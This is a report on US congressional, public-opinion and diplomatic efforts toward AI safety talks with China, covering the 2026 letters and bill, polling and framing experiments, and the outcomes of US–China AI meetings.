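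Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further on September 23 and sent Trump a letter asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* lists the topics they wanted the talks to cover: standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verification. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*. They cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as proof that rivals can check each other's compliance, and said that the United States should not wait for China before strengthening its own safeguards.

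Trump had more or less answered them the day before at the UN General Assembly. He rejected the idea of a global body to govern AI and said he would not stifle a technology in which the United States was far ahead of China, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr.

The appeals ask for very different things, as the rungs of the ladder of possible agreements show:

| Appeal | Incident channel | Human control of military AI | Shared testing standards | Verified limits on development |
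|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's statement, May 11 | Not among his three requests | Not among his three requests | Red lines for dangerous behaviour | A treaty to ban superintelligence |
| House letter, September 18 | A standing crisis channel | Not among the four requests | Shared standards and red lines | Not among the four requests |
| Senate letter, September 23 | Not among the listed topics | Human control over autonomous systems | Standards for development and testing | A possible mutual pause, with verification |
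| Liccardo–Kiley bill, September 2026 | A government hotline | Not among the listed risks | Common tests and independent audits | Checks on compliance, but no stated cap |

The supporters of talks in the table disagree widely about what the talks should cover. Sanders and the 17 senators are willing to discuss stopping some development. The 29 House members asked for something much closer to the administration's own proposal, which Bessent had made to his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, on September 20, that each country alert the other to AI incidents.

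### What the Liccardo–Kiley bill would do

Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, both from California, proposed turning some of these requests into law. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes their bill's provisions.

The bill would first remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese counterparts. Liccardo reasons that specialists must agree on measurements and tests before political leaders can usefully negotiate. For example, even if two presidents agreed that dangerous models need testing, someone would still have to decide which tests to use and what score is too high.

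The bill would then direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding safeguards covering model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and ways to verify compliance. Negotiators would focus on loss of human control, AI systems that depart from their intended purposes, major cyber threats, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The president would still run the talks, and a president who disliked the idea could assign a junior team and let the meetings continue without progress. Required monthly updates to Congress would at least make that visible.

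Liccardo said that setting red lines early would "avoid the need for red phones later". His bill provides for both red lines and a direct hotline, which would let the U.S. and Chinese governments communicate urgently about serious AI risks or incidents.

Another provision would bar participants from sharing proprietary intellectual property, sensitive cybersecurity or national security information, and anything that could help with *distillation*, the use of one model's outputs to train another to copy its abilities. The Commerce Department would also have to seek protection against the distillation of American models. These rules address Blumenthal's worry about theft, but they would be awkward to apply. For example, safety research that shows how an AI agent breaks out of a secure system also contains information about how to break into one. Officials would have to decide case by case,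 and cautious ones might refuse the most important exchanges.

The bill would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop common standards with industry, universities and civil society. Congress would still have to provide the money through a spending law.

Whether the bill is bipartisan depends on Kiley's party when he proposed it. The record of a September 2025 House Judiciary Committee hearing, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), lists him with the Republicans, but IANS gives no party for either sponsor a year later. The hearing record therefore shows only that one sponsor is a Democrat and the other had recently sat with the Republicans.

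Liccardo does not reject the idea of a race with China either. His May article, *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), warned against excessive regulation that would "hand China the keys to the 21st century". In September he said that no human would win a race to a superintelligence beyond human control, and that Americans should talk to the Chinese without trusting them. He seems to want the United States to win the ordinary competition with China but to end the race to uncontrollable superintelligence.

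### Laws that limit contact with Chinese experts

IANS does not say which legal barriers the bill would remove, but export law is probably one of them, because it can treat a conversation as an export. An American engineer who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague may need a licence, even if both are in California. Published research is generally exempt. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology covered by its rules, and it added the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025. Sanders's guests could discuss principles in public without difficulty, but a joint test of unreleased models would be much harder to arrange lawfully.

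Congress can also restrict cooperation by limiting how an agency spends its money, as it did with space. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a provision to a spending law. It barred NASA from using its funds to collaborate or coordinate bilaterally with China unless a later law specifically allowed it. Congress has kept renewing the provision, known as the Wolf Amendment, in annual spending laws. Planning a project, hosting a visitor and attending a meeting all cost money, so a limit on funds can stop nearly any official contact without making it a crime.

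Later versions of the law let NASA go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI and then certifies to Congress in advance that the activity poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights violations. The ban does not cover multilateral projects. Even so, the law made staff cautious. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on its Kepler space telescope, but reversed the decision after Wolf objected that his amendment did not require it.

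The provision also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works on AI. Its director took part in talks with Chinese officials in 2011 despite the ban. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the White House office had broken the law. Justice Department lawyers disagreed, arguing that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president from conducting diplomacy through the officials he chose.

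Congress could easily write an AI version of the ban by adding CAISI to the existing paragraph, because the same annual spending bill funds NASA and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. The constitutional argument would probably protect a Treasury secretary negotiating an incident channel, but it would be less help to a technical agency that wanted to run tests with a Chinese laboratory for years. A spending ban would therefore do the most damage to shared standards and verification, which need specialists as well as diplomats. The Liccardo–Kiley bill would instead fund CAISI and approve some contact with China in advance.

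### Members who support both chip controls and talks

Meeks wanted to ban H200 sales to China outright, and nine months later he led the House letter on diplomacy. Two other signatories have worked on chip restrictions. Gabe Amo argued for the Remote Access Security Act on the House floor, and Brad Sherman co-sponsored it.

Those three are a minimum. No Democrat voted against the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, so each signatory who could vote either supported it or did not take part. (Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for Washington, D.C., can't vote on the House floor.) No Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee opposed the AI Overwatch Act or the Chip Security Act in committee, either. The House letter is not evidence of a faction that favours talks and opposes controls.

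The overlap is smaller when measured as the share of chip-bill sponsors who signed the letter. Of the five House Democrats named earlier as sponsors or co-sponsors of chip measures (Sherman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Bill Foster, Jared Golden and Maggie Goodlander), only Sherman signed. But not signing is weak evidence that a member opposes talks, since Liccardo did not sign either and was about to propose a framework for negotiations.

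In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren, a sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act, also signed Van Hollen's letter. The same day, she appeared with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Andy Kim of New Jersey to demand votes on chip controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Kim, a former diplomat and co-sponsor of the MATCH Act, had told Semafor in May that he was open to an AI dialogue but wanted details. Tammy Duckworth, who also signed the letter, had joined Banks, Ted Cruz and other senators of both parties that month to sponsor a resolution urging a tough line on China, according to the Office of Sen. Coons (2026). IANS names only five of the 17 signatories, and Warren is the only one of the five listed above as a sponsor of a chip measure, so the number of senators who both signed the letter and sponsored such a measure could be much higher.

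James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, also holds both views. In a March statement for a hearing on *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics* (2026), he described Chinese technological advances as a national security risk that the United States had to prepare for. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, he called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He said the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

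Members can easily support both chip controls and an incident channel, but chip controls can conflict with a more ambitious agreement that depends on trading chips for restraint. Warren says that Congress should set export policy by law, not leave it to talks between the administration and China that include technology executives. Such a law could leave the president with less to offer China for the mutual pause she asked him to consider, although the two governments might still agree to one because each fears losing control of AI.

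### Republican support and the Democratic position

No Republican signed either letter. The clearest Republican supporter is Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma, who told Semafor that "we need to have some dialogue" to reach some kind of international agreement. Steve Daines of Montana praised Trump's engagement with Xi after the September summit and noted that Bessent and He had discussed AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Daines also warned that the country had to keep leading "in this AI race". He endorsed the relationship in general, which is weaker evidence of support for an AI agreement. Including Kiley, there are at most three possible Republican supporters.

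The short list probably understates Republican acceptance of AI talks with China. Members of Congress rarely write public letters asking a president of their own party to do what he is already planning, and Republicans who disliked the talks could have said so. Some have distinguished contact with Beijing from concessions to it. Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the House version of the MATCH Act, had visited China with a House delegation in September 2025, Newsday reported, although the visit was about military communication, not AI. But Republicans could be silent out of loyalty to Trump as easily as agreement with him, and their silence might not last under a Democratic president.

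Worry about AI on the right has not produced many calls for talks with China either. At Sanders's event, Tegmark joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Responsible Statecraft noted that Bannon considers AI among the most dangerous technologies in history. It also noted that two Republican senators, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had introduced bills to restrict AI's use in fields such as medicine, which can be done without an agreement with China.

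Support is broader among Democrats but is still not a party position. The 17 senators are a little over a third of the party's 47-member caucus. The 29 House signatories equal about one-seventh of the number of Democrats who voted for the Remote Access Security Act. Ted Lieu, the fourth-ranking House Democrat, signed, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, did not. Around the time of the summit, Schumer focused on chips and accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store". Democrats were asking Trump to negotiate with Xi on AI while attacking him for what he gave Xi on other issues.

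Signing a letter also takes a member of Congress only a few minutes and commits no money, and a president can ignore it. In August 2025, senators warned Trump in a letter against negotiating away the American advantage in AI chips (Office of Sen. Warner, 2025). Four months later, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The September letters can't be credited with the incident channel either, because Van Hollen's group began by endorsing discussions that the administration was reportedly already planning.

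The letters are better evidence of what members consider safe to say. The 29 House Democrats signed less than seven weeks before an election, when being called soft on China could have hurt them. Some hold safe seats and risked little, but if framing AI as a rivalry with China had made it politically dangerous to support talks, far fewer members would probably have signed.

The new Democratic Congress will test members' support for AI talks more than signing a letter did. Meeks, Warren and Maria Cantwell, who also signed the Senate letter, are the senior Democrats on the committees that handle foreign affairs, export controls and commerce, which normally puts them in line to be chairs. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress begins will lapse, so someone would have to reintroduce the Liccardo–Kiley framework. Meeks could then schedule a vote on it in his committee, and Democratic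 appropriators could give CAISI the $100 million.

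## What polls and framing experiments show

Members of Congress who ask for AI talks with China take less political risk if their voters want talks too. Most Americans say it matters at least somewhat that their country leads in AI. Far fewer seem to regard competition with China as the main purpose of AI policy, and in most polls that make people choose, majorities prefer safety or cooperation to speed. It is much less certain whether hearing about a race turns people against cooperation, because only one sizeable experiment, from 2018, seems to have tested this.

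### How many voters hold the frame

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked how important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence" (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
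| Republicans and people who lean Republican | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and people who lean Democratic | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

So majorities of both parties share the goal, but Republicans care about it more, and older people care far more than the young.

The research organisation RAND asked 2,000 Americans a similar question in the spring of 2025. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated US leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest was "a resounding yes". But a 6 is only one point above the middle of the scale. The total in the Pew Research Center survey is 77% if "somewhat important" answers count as support, so RAND and Pew may have found much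 the same opinion and described it differently.

In RAND's survey, people who said they knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while worry about China leading comes from their broader views of that country. This is plausible, but the survey only shows a correlation. People who like new technology may both learn more about AI and want their country to be good at it.

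Wanting the United States to lead in AI is also a weaker position than the China-competition frame, which makes the contest the chief purpose of AI policy. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC comes closer to testing the frame because it asked about several priorities. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half rated competing with China that highly, with Republicans more likely to do so than Democrats.

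American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, offered people a way to reject the idea of a race altogether. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 people, matched to the population of registered voters, from May 1 to 5, 2026. One possible answer was that AI is not a "race" because everyone benefits from technological progress. A quarter of the sample chose it. Among Democrats 35% did, while only 21% said winning the race was very important. Among Republicans 49% called winning very important. (The think tank's summary says that 54% of Americans consider winning at least somewhat important, but its detailed results add up to 50%.)

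Some people who chose the answer about everyone benefiting probably like technology and have no view on China. Even so, the difference between the parties' voters is larger than any difference between their leaders' speeches. Democrats in Congress talk about the race far more readily than Democratic voters endorse it.

Many voters who think China is ahead don't want to race. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% of adults said that China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were unsure. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's model that spring, it found that the United States was ahead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, by 43% to 30%, yet they cared less about leading. In the models of racing, news about who is ahead changes how much risk a competitor will take, but voters' views on racing seem to depend more on their party than on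 who they think is ahead.

### The 2018 experiment

The polls can't show what the race story does to people who hear it, because someone who already distrusts China may be quicker to believe the story. To separate cause from effect, a researcher has to decide at random who hears what. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* sets them out. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

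YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and narrowed them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled American adults in gender, age, race and education, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to search the data for a striking result.

Everyone began by reading that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was starting, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The others each read one of three continuations, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

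- **Nationalist message (505 people).** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project and says it puts China on a path to "getting there first".
- **War-risk message (493 people).** The two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. Elon Musk warns that national competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
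- **Common-humanity message (492 people).** The same warning about catastrophic accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking, who says that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers can create it for the good of the world.

All participants then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Its examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

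The percentages below combine people who agreed strongly and somewhat. The average scores are calculated from the published answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with each "don't know" counted as the overall average.

| What people read | Agreed on military investment | Average score | Agreed on cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% | 0.55 |
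| Nationalist message | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% | 0.46 |
| War-risk message | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity message | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% | 0.60 |

Nearly half of every group agreed with each statement, and the messages changed little. Zhang and Dafoe found one clear effect, that the war-risk message lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure matches the relative fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by only about three percentage points.

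The nationalist message most resembles what politicians say now. It did not raise support for military investment, which was slightly lower than in the control group. Support for cooperation was also lower, by 0.09 on the scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With groups of about 500, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way, so the real effect could have been anything from a fall of about 0.24 to a small rise. The experiment therefore rules out a large fall in support for cooperation, but not a moderate one.

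The one clear effect is also uncertain. Testing three messages against two statements makes six comparisons, and if no message had an effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. The common-humanity message also included the same warning about accidents, word for word, but had almost no effect on military investment. Perhaps Musk's quotation mattered because he blamed the competition itself for war, while Hawking blamed the technology in his.

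Zhang and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion. Most people did not treat military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that supporters of one always opposed the other. GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that the correlation was strongest, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risk message. Zhang and Dafoe argue that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain that military investment may make cooperation with China less likely. They suggest testing longer articles or videos that explain this.

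A more basic problem with using the experiment to judge the race frame is that even the control group read that an arms race was beginning. Comparing the groups can therefore show the effect of adding a nationalist argument to that frame, but not the effect of the frame itself.

The survey also predates ChatGPT, the American chip controls and DeepSeek, and it described OpenAI to respondents as a non-profit. A short article may now have less effect on people who have formed their own opinions of AI, or more effect if a Chinese lead seems realistic to them.

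No experiment of comparable size since then appears to have varied a message about China and measured support for an AI agreement. Rachel Myrick's experiment with a security threat from China measured divisions between the parties, not support for a deal. A useful new experiment would include a group that read nothing about China, and would measure support separately for an incident channel, shared testing standards and verified limits. It would need about 2,000 people in each group, four times as many as in 2018, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 on Zhang and Dafoe's scale.

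### Whether leading matters and what to give up for it

A September 2026 poll found that many Americans think competing with China in AI is important but still put safety first. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. The Arabic-language news site El Balad, in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China, and 81% said that safety should come before staying ahead. Since 69 and 81 add up to 150, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. Lobbyists and safety campaigners could both quote the poll accurately to support their positions.

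Several other pollsters have asked about the trade-off directly. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates a more cautious path, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024 and shared the results with TIME. Fox News polled registered voters, and Balara (2025) reports the results in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026) reports that survey in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and names no outside client. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026. That same month, YouGov polled 1,000 registered voters for ReThink Media and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report by 余, gives the results.

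| Source | Who ran or paid for the poll | Alternative to racing ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | AI Policy Institute | A "careful controlled approach" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred it |
| Balara | Fox News | Careful development to manage risks | 8 in 10 preferred it |
| Swartz | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority preferred it |
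| Goddard | Politico | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Respondents split |
| 余 | NTI and ReThink Media | Cooperating with China to reduce AI risks | 85% preferred it |

The largest majorities come from questions that made caution seem to have little downside. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even someone worried only about China could choose it. The other option was to move "as fast as possible", which sounds reckless. The NTI question likewise set cooperation against winning the race as quickly as possible, with no option for people who want to win at a sensible speed.

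Politico's question stated the downside of slowing AI development, and respondents were divided, even though 63% of them saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Change Research stated the downside of stricter rules but still found a majority for them. The results may differ because Change Research asked about rules and Politico about slowing down, and a voter can hope that rules will turn out to have no downside. But the two firms also polled different people five months apart, and nobody randomly assigned respondents to the two wordings, so this explanation is a guess.

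The sponsors' interests don't explain the overall pattern. Fox News and Quinnipiac University do not campaign for AI safety, and they found majorities about as large as the campaigners did. Gallup likewise found that only 9% of adults wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible at the cost of safety and data security rules, and that 79% of Republicans wanted to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly.

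Poll sponsors choose which questions to ask. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, which warns that restrictions may let China take the lead, a plurality agreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. The project concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership can weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority wanted rapid development. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of the research, warns that results depend heavily on how questions are framed, who is asked and when.

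Swartz explains these results by saying that voters care about both competing with China and safety, and that most choose safety when they have to pick one. In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if American companies became less competitive.

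### Agreements with China and international rules

There is less evidence on public support for a deal with Beijing than for safety rules at home. The most direct evidence is the NTI poll, in which 79% of registered voters said that cooperating with China to reduce catastrophic threats served American national security. About three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation. But the question grouped AI with nuclear risks and bioterrorism, so some people may have been thinking mainly of nuclear weapons. Only 34% said that the United States should treat China as a rival in AI development, including 46% of people aged 65 and over and 15% of those under 30.

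About a week before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, an American Compass poll found that 55% of China hawks wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation, while 24% wanted a hard line. The poll counted people as hawks if they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment in the United States and chip exports to China, and 39% of the sample met that definition. The deal in question was about trade, so the result is only indirect evidence on AI, but it shows that people who favor confrontation on specific issues may still want their president to negotiate.

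Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared preferences for national and international regulation in seven countries. They surveyed 14,239 people, including 2,012 Americans, through the survey company Dynata in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the features were randomized, the researchers can calculate how much each one adds to a proposal's popularity.

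Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Whether the proposal was international had only about a quarter as much effect. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

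Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to embrace international governance because of their countries' competitive position. That would fit the idea that rivalry makes agreement harder, but the study compares only two countries with five others, and the United States and China differ from the rest in many ways besides AI. The researchers also did not vary any message about China, so the experiment can't show that talk of a race caused the difference.

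Making a proposal international neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered support among American respondents, so the result does not show that they oppose international rules. Their preference for safety was among the strongest in the seven countries. An international rule that they saw as a safety measure could therefore be popular, though mostly because of its safety aim rather than because it was international. The proposals did not say which countries would take part, and an American who imagined an agreement with Britain and Japan might feel differently about one with China.

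A University of Maryland survey on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, presented arguments against an agreement before asking respondents to decide. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that constraints on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies that used such weapons. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty banning their development and an international agency to enforce the ban, with no significant difference between the parties. At least a third of the sample must have found an opposing argument convincing and supported the treaty anyway. The argument about enemies is close to the race frame, but it doesn't name China, and autonomous weapons are easier to dislike than more capable chatbots.

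### Why voters oppose chip sales

The public is at least as restrictive as Congress on chip sales to China. American Compass gave people the arguments for and against selling advanced AI chips to China, asked them to choose, and then offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. In the end, 58% wanted to ban all sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced. Half of Democrats and 67% of Republicans supported the ban. Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's best, resembles the compromise that a third of people chose.

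The think tank has campaigned for a complete ban, and in its question it told respondents that the United States was "far ahead" in chips, which many might not have assumed. But it also gave arguments for both sides, and the majority is large enough that most people would probably still favour some restriction if the wording were fairer.

American Compass asked the 909 people who opposed at least some chip sales which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44% chose the argument that AI is dangerous technology, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime. Only 17% chose the argument that the United States is in a race with China and should build the biggest possible lead. Among those who would sell older chips, 18% chose the race argument, while 29% chose the argument that China steals technology from American companies and then pushes them out.

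So most voters who want chip controls do not give the race as their main reason. Someone who fears dangerous technology in Chinese hands might accept an agreement that made the technology safer or limited it in both countries. Someone who wants the biggest possible lead would have less to gain from an agreement.

### The gap between voters and officials

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Voters appear harder to persuade. A poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers, found AI guardrails more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, interpreted the result as a disconnect between people in power and voters.

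Congress and the public do differ in their priorities, but the gap is easy to exaggerate because it compares what members choose to talk about with how people answer a pollster's questions. No one has put the same trade-off questions to a representative sample of members, and many who talk about a race also say they want AI to be safe. About 9% of Congress has signed letters or sponsored a bill in favour of talks, but that figure does not measure how many members would say yes if a pollster asked them.

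Some of the gap may come from social position more than from political office. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but were no more or less supportive of international rules. In the Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans with a bachelor's degree called AI leadership extremely or very important, against 39% of those without one. Most members of Congress are highly educated and well paid, so they might lean towards AI leadership even without lobbying.

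If the gap is as wide as the polls suggest, politicians have more freedom to support an agreement than their speeches imply. According to the NTI poll, a Republican senator who voted for a modest deal would have the support of most of the party's voters. A gap that wide would also mean that if the race frame obstructs agreements, it does so mainly through officials, advisers and lobbyists, and only weakly through public demand. An American negotiator who told Beijing that voters would never accept a deal would not be very convincing, though the same claim about Congress might be.

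Public support would not be enough to get an agreement ratified. Polls measure how many people agree better than they measure how much those people care. A minority that strongly objects to a deal with China could matter more in a Republican primary than a large majority that mildly approves. Republicans and older people are the most attached to the US lead in AI, and older people vote at higher rates.

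Support could also fall once an agreement had specific terms. The questions above were about cooperation, safety and rules, not foreign inspectors visiting an American data centre or a cap on OpenAI's next model. Opponents would describe those terms in their own way, and party leaders would take sides. Myrick's finding that responses to a threat from China mostly followed domestic politics suggests that many voters would then follow their party. The widespread belief that China is ahead could raise or lower support for a cap, because some people would expect it to stop China from pulling further away and others would think it committed the United States to second place.

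Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and they might represent as few as 17 states. A national poll of 1,000 people includes, on average, only 20 from each state, which is far too few for a hesitant senator to learn what voters at home think.

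## What US–China AI talks achieved from 2024 to 2026

Talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to a direct test of the obstruction claim, because they show what the two governments will agree to while Washington treats AI as a race. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in at least six official meetings between May 2024 and November 2026: a session in Geneva, a round of trade talks and four summits. These meetings produced a pledge on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. American officials have also described promises about military AI and "joint guardrails", but neither government seems to have put them in writing.

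### Two meetings under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House called the exchange candid and constructive, and said American officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said that its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither government announced an agreement.

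Chip controls were a Chinese grievance from the first meeting. A week earlier, Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, giving the Chinese diplomats a new complaint. They still attended, and neither account mentions China rejecting a proposal because of the controls. The two governments later discussed a second round but never held one under Biden.

At a summit in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of the official talks modest and this pledge the most significant. The pledge was a statement that each government included in its own account of the meeting, not a signed agreement as Werbach (2025) describes it in *U.S.-China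 AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. The matching accounts make the pledge harder for either government to deny.

The pledge required little of the United States, which had adopted the same rule as its own policy in 2022. It does not provide for inspections or cover AI that interprets warnings of an attack or recommends targets, although a faulty warning could mislead the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government withdrew the pledge when new trade restrictions followed. Sixteen days after the pledge, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls again, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons.

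### How AI became part of the trade talks

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the two governments held no official AI dialogue for the next 20 months. They reached a trade truce in autumn 2025, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

The United States and China took up AI again at the Beijing summit of May 14 and 15, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the summit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and predicted that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts.

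The May announcement did not specify who would run the dialogue. Diplomats and science officials had run the Geneva talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, said that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating the AI discussions. It described this as practical because the trade teams meet often and have a stable channel, and predicted that the talks would tend to focus on export controls and the governance of AI models.

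Having trade negotiators handle the AI talks could help or harm an agreement. They can offer tariff cuts or chip licences in return for concessions on AI, which the diplomats in Geneva could not easily do. But a dispute over soybeans or minerals could interrupt talks about runaway AI agents, and trade officials may know little about testing models.

The first exchange took place on the weekend of September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry counted this as the "first dialogue on AI" under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House seems to have agreed, because it announced after the summit that the "next" exchange would happen by November.

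### Two accounts of the same agreements

The governments published separate accounts of the September summit. After the Shenzhen summit in November, most of the American account came from remarks by Bessent and Trump.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November |
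| Incident channel (September) | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology (September) | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Military AI (November) | Humans must take part in military decisions (Bessent) | AI must always remain under human control (Xi) |
| Guardrails (November) | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" (Trump) | More communication and coordination on AI safety risks (Xi) |

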